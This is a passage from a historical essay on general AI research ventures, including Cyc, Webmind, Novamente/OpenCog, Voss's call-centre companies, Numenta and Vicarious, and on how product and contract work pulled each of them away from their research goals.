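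MYCIN's designers kept its rules separate from the code that applied them. Removing the medical rules left an empty "shell" that could hold rules for repairing machines or approving loans. A company could sell the same shell to many customers and leave each to supply the knowledge.

DENDRAL had begun with a more general question, how to mechanise scientific reasoning, and used chemistry as the test case. A related program, META-DENDRAL, derived new chemical rules from data. But the shells that reached the market relied on people to write the rules, so their intelligence was, in Voss and Jovanović's terms, external.

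Some of the founders came from universities. The Computer History Museum's *AI* (2020), the transcript of a reunion of expert-systems pioneers, lists Feigenbaum under two companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge. A graduate of MIT's AI laboratory founded another company, Gensym, in 1986. The National Research Council regards this movement as a benefit of public funding, because graduates carried the methods into industry. A professor trying to build a general reasoning system might have seen it as the loss of good colleagues, but the companies had not lost their focus, since they had set out to sell expert systems.

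The market disappointed them within a few years. Companies making expensive computers designed for Lisp, the main AI programming language, collapsed when cheaper general-purpose workstations became good enough. Expert systems were brittle, as the AI pioneer John McCarthy had argued, and a small change in knowledge or practice could make one useless. Buyers grew doubtful. *AI memories*, one industry observer's recollections, describes how Inference, a leading firm, turned unsuccessfully to general programming tools, while Carnegie Group seems to have concentrated on manufacturing. Aion lasted longer, perhaps because it sold to companies with IBM mainframes.

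The technology outlasted many of the firms. One review estimated that by the late 1990s more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use and the North American market was worth about $250 million a year. Customers evidently found narrow systems worth paying for, but the research needed to broaden them had few obvious buyers.

### The argument over general programs

Nils Nilsson, who had edited the Shakey reports and directed SRI's AI centre, thought it was time for the field to return to its original goal. His *Eye on the Prize* (1995) recalls that early AI researchers mainly wanted programs with the general problem-solving abilities of people. They had since turned to what he called performance programs, which were highly competent in one specialised area. He argued that the field was starting to move back toward programs with general, humanlike competence, which would use the specialised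 programs as tools, much as people do.

Nilsson's complaint is milder than the one Voss and Jovanović made later. If a general program needs tools, the specialised work of the 1970s and 1980s was useful preparation, as long as somebody eventually built the program that would use them. A specialist could accept this and reasonably leave the general program to someone else. Nilsson's worry makes most sense if nearly everyone was leaving it to someone else.

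Frederick Hayes-Roth put more weight on visible results, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence* (1997) that a field should be able to demonstrate incremental progress, if not every day or week. He thought many of AI's funders agreed. They had a practical reason to, since a funder who sees no results for ten years can't easily tell a hard problem from a mistaken approach.

Work with applied targets did produce techniques that were used later. One of the speech systems, Hearsay-II, divided its knowledge among separate modules that communicated through a shared database called a blackboard, and AI researchers later used the design for other problems. The Bakers' statistical approach became the basis of commercial dictation. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, the US military used an AI system called DART to plan the movement of troops and equipment. A former head of the agency reportedly said that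 DART alone had justified all of the agency's investment in AI up to then.

But Shakey, which had no customer to satisfy, did at least as well. Its route-finding method, A*, now helps produce driving directions, according to SRI International's *75 Years of Innovation*. Its layered control software, with physical actions at the bottom and planning above them, reappeared in the car that won DARPA's desert race in 2005, as Robohub's *Shakey Is First Robot to Receive IEEE Milestone Award* recounts. Shakey and the speech systems both had a concrete task that could expose a bad idea, and that seems to have mattered more than whether anyone wanted to buy the result.

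### Cyc and its patient backers

A project begun in the 1980s tried to build the general system that Nilsson wanted, and continued for about 40 years. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, had written two programs that discovered new ideas by applying rules of thumb. The first rediscovered prime numbers, and the second helped him win a tournament for designing fleets of imaginary warships. Both eventually stopped producing interesting ideas. Lenat concluded that a program needs a huge store of common sense before it can keep learning, and that people would have to enter most of it by hand.

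Lenat thought expert systems were brittle because they lacked common sense. He liked to tell the story of a medical program that diagnosed measles in his rusty car. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) presented common sense as the remedy. Lenat (1995) gave examples of the facts they were entering: you have to be awake to eat, and dividing a lump of peanut butter gives you two smaller lumps, but sawing a table in two doesn't give you two tables. Textbooks and encyclopedias seldom mention such facts because their writers assume that everyone knows them.

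The plan had three phases. By 1988 the team would encode 400 encyclopedia articles of different kinds, and by 1993 another 30,000. Lenat and his colleagues estimated that this would take 150 person-years. From 1993 they would use Cyc to solve problems in AI and sell commercial applications. Lenat compared the hand-coding to priming a pump. At some point, the system would contain enough knowledge to learn by reading, and after that it would make discoveries through its own experiments.

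Lenat found an unusually undemanding funder in the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium formed by American technology companies alarmed by a Japanese national AI programme. He joined it in 1984. For the first ten years, he recalled in MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005), the project's managers only had to report on their work once or twice a year.

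The project became an independent company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s as the consortium wound down. It won its first substantial government contract in 1996, and by 2005 government agencies were providing about half of its revenue. Most of the rest came from companies that wanted to search several databases with a single query. Cycorp had 54 employees besides Lenat, was profitable and had no debt. Its employees owned all the shares, so no outside investor could push for a sale. Lenat acknowledged that "we have had to tack with the funding winds" and said that perhaps half of the funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go.

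Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* (2025), a critical retrospective based on decades of papers, talks and deleted web pages, is the fullest account of the project's outcome. Liu estimates that Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to build. Estimates of the early spending conflict. Cycorp has claimed on its website that $100 million was spent on the project in the decade before the company was founded, while Liu puts the total at only $60 million by 2002, including $25 million from the military.

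Lenat repeatedly pushed back the date by which he expected Cyc to learn on its own. In 1990 he expected this by 1995, and in 1995 he expected it within ten years. In 2001, when Cyc held about 1.5 million assertions, he hoped internet volunteers would help bring it to 100 million by 2007. He spoke of "the doneness of Cyc" in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), when a new company, Lucid, was offering the system to banks and hospitals. When Lenat died in 2023, Cyc still could not learn by reading ordinary text.

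### Did the contracts divert Cyc?

Lenat's estimate suggests that they did. If staff time was divided in the same proportion as the money, Cycorp diverted half the time of its 55 people, or about 27 person-years, every year. Some of this work was part of the plan, which had always included commercial applications. But the plan put them after the main work of encoding, and Cycorp had to start selling before Cyc could read.

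Some of the contract work drew on the general system. For the Cleveland Clinic, which wanted to find patients for medical studies, Cycorp added about 120,000 assertions, or 0.5% of the knowledge base. Lenat said that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were in the knowledge base before the project. If so, this was close to an on-path product, since the customer was paying to use the common sense that Cycorp had spent decades collecting.

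In anonymous online comments that Liu quotes but calls unverified, a former employee describes programmers on other projects writing special-purpose code late at night to make the next day's demo work. According to this account, Lenat believed that Cyc had derived the answers by general reasoning, and nobody corrected him because there was always another demo. Lenat, the company's founder, had spent his career warning against narrow systems, but this account fits the Narrow AI trap that Voss and Jovanović describe.

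Even so, the diversion doesn't explain the failure. Even if contracts took half of all the work ever done on Cyc, that would leave 1,000 person-years for the core problem, more than six times what the 1985 plan allowed for the encoding. Cyc was also behind schedule before it took on any contracts. The consortium gave Lenat ten years with hardly any demands, and at the end of them the pump was not primed. A defender could answer that the original estimate was too low, and that losing half the staff to contracts made the resulting delay much longer. But by 2015 Lenat considered the pump 95% primed, which meant that by his own measure Cyc was no longer short of common sense, and autonomous learning still didn't follow.

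The remaining obstacle was turning ordinary English into Cyc's logical language. In a 2006 trial of a system for gathering facts automatically, human reviewers judged only about half of its sentences correct. Liu suspects that much of what people write can't be translated into such a language. Liu also thinks Lenat was wrong to dismiss neural networks, which learn from examples, as a search for a "free lunch", though the mistake was easier to see by the time Liu was writing, after language models had succeeded. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* gives a more favourable view from Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years and credits it with lasting techniques for reasoning at scale and representing context.

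Cycorp's customers put little pressure on it to solve the language problem. At the Cleveland Clinic, a doctor typed a question, Cyc suggested pieces of a formal query, and the doctor picked the right ones. The clinic could therefore get its list of patients without Cyc fully understanding the question. Cycorp also didn't submit Cyc to the public tests that other AI researchers used. As a result, it had paying customers for more than 20 years without learning from them whether its central idea worked.

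MIT Technology Review remarked in 2005 that most venture capitalists would have written off the investment long ago or demanded that the chief executive leave. They might have turned Cyc into an ordinary database company, or closed it and freed several dozen capable people to try something else. Employee ownership protected Lenat from both outcomes, and he kept to his original approach until he died.

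## Webmind, 1997 to 2001

Unlike the employee-owned Cycorp, Webmind Inc. depended on outside investors throughout. The New York start-up had an equally general goal and lasted less than four years. Ben Goertzel, who led its research and later helped to popularise the term AGI, wrote the fullest account, *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001), a week after the company closed. It is one participant's account, and Goertzel had a reason to describe the technology as nearly finished because he was still telephoning possible investors, but he was also candid about the company's mistakes.

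### A mind made of agents

Goertzel wanted to create and sell "the world's first truly intelligent computer program". As an academic he had developed a theory he called the psynet model, in which a mind is a large population of small programs, or agents. Each agent looks for patterns in the others and in incoming data, and can create new agents to represent what it finds. No single agent is intelligent, but Goertzel expected intelligence to emerge from their interactions.

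The theory didn't explain how to build such a system. His first attempt, in 1994, did little except use up the computer's memory. He then thought of spreading the agents over many computers linked by the internet. He hoped a program that could read the web, understand much of it and add to it would help turn the internet into a "global brain".

The company, first called Intelligenesis, originally planned to sell the general system. An early company paper by Goertzel, *WebMind*, described it as a program businesses could use to answer questions about their text and figures. In early 1998, the family of Lisa Pazer, a co-founder and former Wall Street analyst, provided the seed money, but it was enough for only about three months. The founders decided to use pieces of the unfinished system, the AI Engine, to predict financial markets, and to live on the proceeds while they built the rest.

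This spin-off product strategy is attractive because the researchers have already written some of the code and customers' money pays for writing more. But before the cash runs out, the product has to earn more than it costs to finish, sell and support.

### Five products

The Market Predictor was Pazer's idea. On Wall Street she had seen analysts who studied numbers and analysts who followed the news work in separate rooms, and she asked Goertzel whether one program could do both jobs. He thought this would be easy compared with building human-level intelligence. At first the AI Engine analysed the news and separate software analysed the prices. The team then realised that a simpler system could handle the news as well, and made that system the product.

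In late 1998 the company was showing its technology to financial firms, and it told the trade journalist John Rogers that adding its text data to five trading models had raised their profits by 300% to more than 1,100% and their share of winning trades from 57% to about 84%. Such large claims may not have helped sales. Goertzel found it almost impossible to convince anyone that a market prediction system worked, because buyers had met too many frauds and too many clever people who were fooling themselves. The only way to check such a system is to trade with it for a long time, so it would take years to show that a product meant to bring in money within months actually worked. In the end the system was used mainly in a small hedge fund, arranged through the contacts of Andy Siciliano, a former head of foreign exchange at UBS who became the company's chief executive in April 1999.

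By then the company had money from Siciliano and a Chicago venture capital firm, and it was looking for a product that would be easier to sell than the Market Predictor and easier to finish than the AI Engine. It tried filtering financial message boards, where worthwhile posts were hard to find. The first version showed users the messages that the Market Predictor found most informative. This worked badly because messages that helped to predict prices weren't always worth reading. A hundred posts insulting Microsoft, for example, might help to predict its share price, but nobody would want to read them. The team therefore developed other ways of sorting messages and called the result NewsCruncher, which attracted plenty of interest but no sales.

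The company decided that message boards were too specialised and built a general tool for sorting documents, the Classification System. Specialists from Waikato University in New Zealand worked on it, using fairly standard machine-learning methods and some code from the AI Engine that helped turn each document into a list of numbers for comparison. The system gained a few customers during 2000, including the US office of a Swiss bank. The company signed its first commercial partnership on June 7, 2000, nearly three years after its incorporation, according to U.S. 1 Newspaper's *Artificial IQ* (2000). The partner was NetCurrents, which monitored what people wrote online about companies.

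Goertzel claimed that the Classification System was 98% accurate, against 40–60% for its competitors, but he described no test. Internet News reported in *NetCurrents Scores Real-Time Technology Patent* that NetCurrents also took a permanent licence for similar technology from another firm, MindfulEye. NetCurrents may only have needed a new supplier, since it isn't clear whether it took the licence before or after Webmind failed.

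The last two products were for search and shopping. The search product used the AI Engine indirectly. The engine was good at finding relationships between words and could export them as rules, rather like a thesaurus. A much lighter program then used these rules to index documents. Goertzel believed this was the world's best search engine, but he named no customer for it. The Recommendation System let people shop with vague requests, such as one for a cheap computer with a very big monitor. He mentioned it only briefly and didn't say whether it used the engine or how well it sold.

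### Products that did not need the engine

In *Digital Intuition*, a technical overview of the project from March and April 2001, Goertzel recalled that in 1998 the company had expected to base its products directly on the AI Engine. If it had, each improvement made for a customer might also have improved the general system. But the team found in both market prediction and text sorting that simpler programs were good enough, were easier to tune and needed fewer computers. The company was short of cash, so it had little choice but to use them.

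From then on, work on the two main products did little for the engine. Making the Classification System better at recognising complaints about a bank, for example, did not make the engine any better at reasoning. The Classification System had become so separate from the engine that, when Webmind closed, staff in the New Zealand office set out to rebuild and sell the system themselves, without the AI Engine's developers.

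The early product work may have been more useful to the research than the later product work. Goertzel's team used the first version of the engine to look for links between the news and the markets. Experiments with that version showed that running the system across many machines was much harder than expected, and that a small collection of agents would never be enough. The products still relied partly on the engine, so its faults mattered to the business. Once the products had their own simpler code, they could succeed or fail without anyone learning much about the engine.

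Rule export reconnected the search and classification products to the engine, but this mainly helped the products. The engine was too slow to run inside most of them. Webmind therefore could not sell a product that depended fully on the engine until the engine was ready, and working on products it could sell immediately would do little to finish the engine.

The company had 130 staff at one point, 60 of them in Brazil. In March 2001 about 45 people were developing the AI Engine, 30 of them in Brazil. If both totals describe roughly the same period, only about a third of the staff worked on the core problem. The company needed some of the others as administrators and had hired many specifically to build and sell products, so they were not necessarily diverted from research. A better sign of diversion is the time engineers and scientists spent helping customers. For a long while, each sale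 of the Classification System led to weeks or months of work on the buyer's data, and the company was slow to realise that it should charge for this.

At the start of 2001 the engine's developers also split their own work into two branches. The "Conversation Engine" led toward general intelligence, while the "IR Engine", for information retrieval, was meant to support products such as search. The IR Engine's first release was due in the summer, before the next conversational version, and business needs were to determine many of its later features. Some of the work served both branches, but the split clearly moved core staff toward what the market wanted. It came only a few months before the company closed, so it can't explain why the engine was already late.

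### Why the engine was late

The team had changed the design repeatedly since 1998. Late that summer, it divided the system into modules for reasoning, language, evolutionary learning and other abilities, because a uniform population of agents would have needed too much computing power. By mid-1999 the modules had outgrown the underlying software. Programmers in Brazil spent that autumn and early 2000 rewriting the core from scratch.

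Language was another difficulty. Goertzel's team first tried to teach the system English by having it find patterns in texts. When this didn't work well, they added grammatical rules from databases compiled by linguists. This could look like the Narrow AI trap, with people supplying knowledge that the system was supposed to acquire. Karin Verspoor, who directed the language work, told U.S. 1 Newspaper in June 2000 that hard-coded knowledge would lead to a dead end unless the system also had tools for learning on its own. The team's answer was "Baby Webmind", which was meant to learn what words meant by acting in a simple simulated world of files and data. It might, for instance, understand moving house by comparing it with moving a file between folders. The team still did not have this kind of learning working in April 2001.

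Version 0.5, completed at the start of 2001, was the first to run all the modules together. It had more than 750,000 lines of Java code and hundreds of settings that affected one another. The team had to run many experiments to find good settings, but the system was hundreds of times too slow even for serious teaching. One of the Brazilian engineers rewrote its most important thought processes in about 5,000 lines of C, a faster language, and Goertzel expected this and other changes to solve the problem.

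Goertzel's forecasts had been wrong before. In an April 1999 press release, Intelligenesis (1999) promised version 1.0 by the end of that year. By March 2001 delivery was planned for autumn 2002, so after nearly two more years of work the expected finish was further away than it had been in 1999. He nevertheless estimated that the team had written 85–90% of the code for "real AI". This is a poor measure of progress for a system nobody had yet been able to teach, because teaching it might have shown that much of the code was wrong.

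### How the money ran out

The seed money would have lasted until spring 1998. An article in the *Wall Street Journal* then brought in enough investment from readers to keep the company going for about six more months, and a friend's loan covered the gap until the Chicago firm invested in early 1999. More than once, money reached the bank only hours before payroll was due.

Nothing in Goertzel's essay suggests that these investors ordered the company to build narrow products. Few of them understood the technology, and many seem to have accepted that it was a gamble. A partner at the Chicago firm told potential backers that they would either become extremely rich or have a story to tell about their part in an interesting swindle. In 1999 the venture capitalists wanted to invest more than the founders would accept. They advised keeping a larger reserve, but the founders expected revenue soon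 and thought it would be easy to raise more. Most of the pressure to sell products came from the company's short runway, which the founders could have extended in 1999 by taking the extra money.

One later investor, an overseas media company, did have specific plans for Webmind's software. In the summer of 2000 it agreed in outline to invest several million dollars, connect the software to its own systems and help sell it in its home country. The negotiations lasted eight months, while technology shares collapsed and many potential customers stopped buying or went out of business. The investor withdrew while the two sides were arranging the bank transfer, according to the bankruptcy notice from Webmind Inc. Goertzel and his colleagues offered to concede every disputed point and change the business substantially, but the investor was no longer interested. Siciliano's contacts then assembled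 another round, but much of it fell through after a news story about a minor scandal involving one of the investors. After about a month of layoffs, the company closed on April 2, 2001.

Webmind started during a boom and needed more money after the boom ended, the danger that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call financing risk. The better-informed New York staff could see the closure coming, but most of the programmers in Brazil learned of it from a short email.

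### Too little time, or the wrong design

Goertzel later wished he had raised enough money at the start to last five years. He pointed out that investors sometimes give chip companies several years to develop a product before expecting any sales. With such funding, Webmind would not have needed the Market Predictor to survive. But he also blamed the company for selling too little. It had no spin-off product with wide appeal, and dozens of the engine's abilities had never been used in any product. He wrote that he should have hired visionary marketers, even if that meant losing a few of his brilliant engineers.

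The first remedy, five years of funding, would have freed staff to work on the engine, while the second would have put more of the company's effort into products. Either might have kept the company open longer, but the engine might still not have worked. Goertzel thought there had been no real way to speed up the research, because the team had to run into dead ends to learn what to do.

His comparison with chips also has a weakness, which he partly acknowledged. A chip company may begin with an overall design that its engineers already understand, whereas Webmind had a theory of mind and kept discovering what else it needed. Five years from early 1998 would have ended in early 2003, just after the planned date for version 1.0, and that date assumed that the new code would be fast enough and that Baby Webmind would learn. Waiting for better hardware would not have been enough, because a hundredfold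 improvement would take about ten years if computers doubled in speed every 18 months.

In *A serious case of JustOneMoreBug* (2008), the software entrepreneur apenwarr read Goertzel's essay as the story of a team that always felt one step from success but found another step each time it completed one. He thought the repeated last-minute rescues were a long run of good luck, and that the investors seemed not to have realised they were paying for research. apenwarr had no inside knowledge of Webmind, but had seen the same habit in software and in business plans. Goertzel's account fits this pattern, since he thought that the engine was three quarters finished and that the company had finally learned how to sell its products just before it closed.

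Employees disagreed about what had gone wrong. Goertzel reported that many who worked on the AI Engine felt it had momentum, and one called it ridiculous to kill the project at that point. Some employees further from the engine were annoyed that the company had spent so much time and money on real AI. They thought the research had held back the business, which is the reverse of the usual complaint. Two technical staff members left to build their own thinking machines because they found the AI Engine too complicated.

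The evidence suggests that the engine was unfinished mainly because its design was unproven, and that the company closed when it did because it was short of money. Product work took time from people who could have helped with the engine, but it didn't cause the rewrites, the slowness or the failure to learn language from texts. More patient investors might have let the team test its main idea, but Cyc's backers had given Lenat ten years and he still did not have a system that could learn by reading.

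A few dozen people continued to work on the AI Engine without pay after the closure. By June 2001, about a dozen former employees were also seeking money for Cognitive Bioscience, which planned to sell software for analysing gene data. The team never got to show that only the last quarter of the engine was missing. Goertzel moved on to a successor with a more structured design. In a talk reproduced in *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023), he attributed the change to the technology of the time, which he said had been inadequate for a decentralised system like Webmind.

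## Small companies that sold products to pay for general AI research, from 2001

Goertzel started another general AI company in 2001, the year Webmind closed, and Peter Voss founded one the same year. Jeff Hawkins started Numenta in 2005, and one of his co-founders left to start Vicarious in 2010. All of them hoped a business would pay for the research, through sales or investment. In every case the research and the business ended up in separate organisations.

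### Voss: research, call centres, research

Before turning to AI, Voss had built a software company in South Africa from a garage to 400 staff and a stock market listing. After selling his share, he spent five years studying intelligence, and in 2001 he started Adaptive AI to turn his ideas into code. The company completed its first general engine in 2008, according to Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI*. Voss's next business, SmartAction, began in 2009 and used the technology in automated phone agents that it sold to call centres.

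Voss told Futurism that selling the technology helped validate his approach but completely shifted the company's focus. "Our AGI research was essentially halted," he said. In early 2014 he therefore formed a separate research company, AGI Innovations, with $4 million. It planned to spend 30 months on a new engine that would understand language better and connect it to perception. Emerj reported that the phone business helped pay for this work, though it isn't clear how much of the $4 million it provided.

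He made the split because of the Narrow AI trap, which he thought a team with a customer waiting could hardly avoid. Researchers in a laboratory without customers don't have to choose between developing a general method and meeting a customer's deadline.

Voss also thought customers were right to buy narrow products. Until AI came close to human level, he told Emerj, "narrow applications are preferable and more effective". A general system that did a thousand office jobs, each at 80% of the quality of the best specialised program, could lose all thousand sales. Its breadth would earn nothing until it could learn a new job about as easily as a new employee, and then it would suddenly be worth a great deal. If the market works this way, general research brings in almost no revenue until it is nearly finished.

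Language models have since weakened the argument. Companies sell the same model to programmers, students and lawyers, and began doing so when the models were still far below human level at many tasks. Buyers will evidently pay for a general model if it saves them from setting up a separate program for each job.

Voss kept research and business apart for about five years. In *The Secret is Out*, he recounts that around 2019 his team had a prototype that gave impressive demonstrations, and that he soon returned to selling the technology, this time through Aigo. To make it reliable enough for call centres, the team added many hand-written rules about language, logic and the customer's business. He says they knew they were stepping into the trap.

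The retailer 1-800-Flowers was an Aigo customer. Voss told the podcast host Seth Earley that the system began with one task, telling customers of one company where their orders were, and grew to about 100 applications across five channels and all 12 companies in the group. Each new application was easier to add because it shared knowledge and context with the earlier ones. Voss's later account suggests that much of the system's reliability came from the rules, although this growth sounds like the work of a general system.

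In late 2024 Voss returned to research. His team removed all hand-written rules and specialised code from the commercial engine and restored vision and other kinds of perception. By early 2026 the company had 12 people, about half of them designing lessons and tests for the system. Voss reports that the system reached the language and reasoning ability of a three- or four-year-old with less than ten person-years of work, and that the team was working on age five. He wants to add about 50 people so that the system can reach adult level in 18 to 24 months, and he considers the remaining work engineering rather than research. Years earlier, he had discussed similar timelines, of 18 months and three years, with Emerj.

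The commercial version had brought in more than $100 million by then. If an employee costs $200,000 a year, Voss's 50 extra people would cost $20 million over two years, less than a fifth of that revenue. But the revenue also had to cover the call-centre business's own costs, including staff. The automation company Capacity bought SmartAction in July 2024 on terms that were not public, according to Dallas Innovates' *Fort Worth’s SmartAction, Provider of AI‑Powered Virtual Agents to Contact Centers*. Whatever Voss received from the businesses, in 2026 he was still looking for a partner to pay for the rest of the research. Commercial work had also taken priority for about ten of the 25 years since he began.

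### Goertzel: contracts, virtual dogs and tokens

Goertzel's new company, Novamente, was much smaller than Webmind, for which he had helped raise $21 million. *Goertzel CV May 2021* (Goertzel, 2021) describes a team of 15 programmers and scientists with two sales and marketing staff. Novamente relied largely on consulting for income and won more than 20 contracts. It built search tools for US Army intelligence, software that measured the sentiment of financial news, and data-mining programs for medical and marketing firms. A sister company, Biomind, had seven programmers and biologists and one salesperson. It raised more than $400,000 from private investors and sold gene-analysis software to customers that included two US government health agencies.

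Consulting leaves little time for research, because each contract needs new work. Suppose a company of Novamente's size, with 17 staff, 15 of them technical, spent $150,000 a year on each employee and earned $200,000 a year from each consultant. Its staff would cost $2.55 million, so about 13 of the technical people would have to work on contracts for the company to break even, leaving two for general AI research. The cost and revenue figures are invented, but the result would change much only if margins were far higher or the contracts themselves advanced the research.

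Some of Novamente's contracts came close to its core problem. US intelligence agencies paid it to work on reasoning about space and time and, as a subcontractor to Lockheed Martin, on a simulation of the brain. It also made software to control dogs in virtual worlds. A virtual dog has to connect words with the things it sees and does, which Goertzel had hoped Baby Webmind would learn to do. The CV lists only two grants before 2010 for general AI research itself: $100,000 from Jeffrey Epstein's foundation in 2001, and one that began in 2008 from an organisation called Enhanced Education.

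Goertzel showed the dogs at a conference in 2009, in a simulation about ambiguous language. The reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) thought this was an elementary problem to spend so long on. Goertzel also pointed to useful scientific findings from AI programs that analysed data. The reporter called this "a strangely antiquated argument", because similar reasoning had led the field to abandon its lofty goals for practical ones decades earlier.

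In 2008 Goertzel launched OpenCog, an open-source version of his design, with money from Novamente and the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI. People he didn't employ could now work on the system. Between 2010 and 2016, grants from a Hong Kong innovation fund paid for six or seven programmers at a time. The grants were for video game characters, toy robots and agents that helped people choose media, but the programmers were developing OpenCog itself, so this work helped the research more than a contract to rate financial news.

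Goertzel's other ventures did less for OpenCog. He was chief scientist of the hedge fund Aidyia from 2011 to 2015 and of the robot maker Hanson Robotics from 2014 to 2019. OpenCog's project page now lists robotics, finance and genomics among its "side quests" and adds that the commercial projects "don't pay the bills". As of 2024, its developers still supported the central database, AtomSpace, but had abandoned many other parts, including the software for Hanson's robots and a language program created at Novamente.

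SingularityNET, which Goertzel founded in 2017, is a marketplace where people can buy and sell AI services, and it also does general AI research. It raised its money differently, by selling digital tokens. Buyers can resell their tokens at any time, so they don't need the company to list its shares within ten years, as a venture fund might. Even without that deadline, Goertzel's attention remained divided, and by May 2021 he held senior positions at nine organisations, including a longevity project, a media company and a token-finance venture.

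Research continues on Hyperon, OpenCog's successor, which combines logical reasoning, neural networks and evolutionary learning around a shared store of knowledge. In spring 2026, Goertzel announced another organisation with two parts in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*. A foundation with an irrevocable mission will hold the open-source code, and a separate company, OpenBGI Labs, will form joint ventures in fields such as medicine and robotics. He was still looking for people to run it and investors to fund it.

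### Was a lack of money to blame?

Goertzel gave a talk in 2006 called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". In 2009 he said that seven years were left, but recalled that the original forecast was for ten years "if we really tried". He told the audience that trying would require money and C++ programmers. A 2014 collection of his essays was still called *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really Really Try*. On this reasoning, 2016 passed without AGI because nobody paid for the work, and the design may have been sound.

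Goertzel argues that a design for a mind with many parts would be short of money because the big gain in intelligence comes only when all the parts work together. Anyone who needs results soon will therefore choose something simpler. He thinks this explains why venture-backed companies and large laboratories haven't built such a mind.

This condition makes the forecast almost impossible to disprove, because Goertzel never said in advance how many dollars would count as really trying. If AGI doesn't arrive, someone can always say the world didn't try hard enough. Webmind also had far more money and staff than Novamente, and its main difficulties were still with the design. More money might have shortened the search for a better design, but it could also have paid for a longer series of rewrites.

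Events have gone against a related claim in Goertzel's same 2026 essay, that the gains from making language models larger had flattened. That September the AGI Society, which he chaired as of 2021, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. The score rose to 99.9% when the testers' software preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Goertzel can fairly point out that the difference came from memory, which he has long said a general system needs. But a commercial laboratory achieved this result by adding memory to the kind of model he considered inadequate. His own design has never had comparable resources, so its failure to keep pace doesn't prove that it couldn't work.

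### Numenta: a theory of the cortex and two businesses

Hawkins had founded the handheld computer maker Palm, and Donna Dubinsky had been its chief executive. They started Numenta with the AI researcher Dileep George to develop a theory from Hawkins's book *On Intelligence*. Hawkins believed that the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, uses much the same method everywhere, learning patterns over time and predicting what will come next. He later said the company had a dual mission of working out how the neocortex operates and using those principles to improve AI.

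Companies approached Jeff Hawkins after his book *On Intelligence* came out, but he had nothing to sell them. Numenta, the company he co-founded, later built Grok, a product that learned patterns in streams of business data and made predictions. *Palm founders are back with Grok, a neuroscience-inspired big data engine* (2012) reports that Numenta had funded itself until then but was now seeking outside capital. Its new chief executive, Rami Branitzky, was responsible for finding revenue and planned to start selling Grok in the first half of 2013. In early trials, Grok had improved customers' results by at least 10%.

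At this point Grok looked like a product that could also advance Numenta's research, because it ran on the company's own cortical learning method. Customers suggested using it for equipment maintenance, power management and web advertising. But Numenta told its newsletter subscribers that customers found Grok hard to deploy, because they lacked clean access to their data and struggled to fit the predictions into their existing work. The company responded with a narrower product that monitored computer systems. The change made commercial sense, but neither obstacle had anything to do with whether Hawkins was right about the brain, so time engineers spent connecting Grok to a customer's database would not help test his theory.

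In August 2015 Numenta licensed Grok to Avik Partners. Numenta planned to make example applications and leave most of the selling to partners. Grok's descendants stayed on the market. ONUG's *Droma* describes their present owner, formerly called Grokstream, as a seller of AI for running computer networks.

Numenta's next business was further from its theory. The company used ideas from its brain research to run large language models more cheaply on ordinary processors. It could sell this to the many companies adopting such models, but doing so made a rival approach to intelligence cheaper. Meanwhile, Hawkins's researchers were working on a system that learns by moving its sensors around objects, as a child might learn about a cup by handling it. The system consists of many copies of one unit, loosely modelled on a column of cells in the neocortex. Each copy can learn a whole object and records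 where the object's features are relative to one another.

Numenta released this system as open-source software in November 2024, with some funding from the Gates Foundation. In January 2025 it made the Thousand Brains Project an independent non-profit organisation with an executive director, Viviane Clay, and seven full-time staff. Numenta promised not to enforce its related patents, and kept the work on language models for itself. Hawkins wanted researchers around the world to join in, which is easier when no company owns the result. Unlike Voss, he didn't say that customers had stopped the research. The split gave each mission its own staff, but the project now has to find donors instead of customers. So far it has a theory and an early working system, but nothing close to the range of abilities of a human cortex.

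### Vicarious: from reading distorted letters to industrial robots

Dileep George left Numenta in 2010 and founded Vicarious with Scott Phoenix. They wanted to build software that could think and learn like a person, and they began with vision. In October 2013 Vicarious announced that its system could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to keep out automated programs, with at least 90% accuracy when trained on one style. Luis von Ahn, who helped invent CAPTCHAs, was unimpressed and said he had counted about 50 such claims since 2003.

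Vicarious's system contained a model of how shapes produce an image, and it looked for the letters that would best explain the image. This let it learn from few examples, while most vision systems of the time needed a great many. Vicarious said it had not designed the system for CAPTCHAs and used them only as a convenient test. The research appeared in *Science* in 2017, four years after the announcement. Investors including Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had already put $40 million into the company in March 2014.

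Vicarious then offered industrial robots for hire. It supplied and set up complete systems for jobs that varied too much for ordinary automation. Two notices on its website about the same $50 million investment, led by Khosla Ventures, present the company in different ways. In one, Vicarious (2020) is working on "narrowing the gap between human and artificial intelligence". The other, *Khosla Bets on AI for Robots That Handle Uncertainty* (2020), describes a start-up focused on robotics.

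Vicarious had raised $250 million by April 2022, when Intrinsic, the robotics software company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, bought its business. The companies did not disclose the price (ChannelE2E, *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious*, 2022), so outsiders can't tell whether the investors made or lost money. Phoenix joined Intrinsic with the engineers, roboticists and business staff. George and a smaller group of researchers joined DeepMind, another Alphabet company, which was working on AGI.

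Vicarious seems to have turned from a general AI company into a robotics company, but it is hard to say why. Investors may have demanded robots, the company may have wanted income before its next funding round, or the founders may have chosen a harder test than reading letters. A robot that handles unfamiliar objects needs vision that learns from a few examples, which is also useful for general AI research. It also needs grippers, safety systems and on-site repairs, none of which helps much with general intelligence. Nobody has published how Vicarious divided its staff between the two kinds of work, although the research team was the smaller part by the time of the sale.

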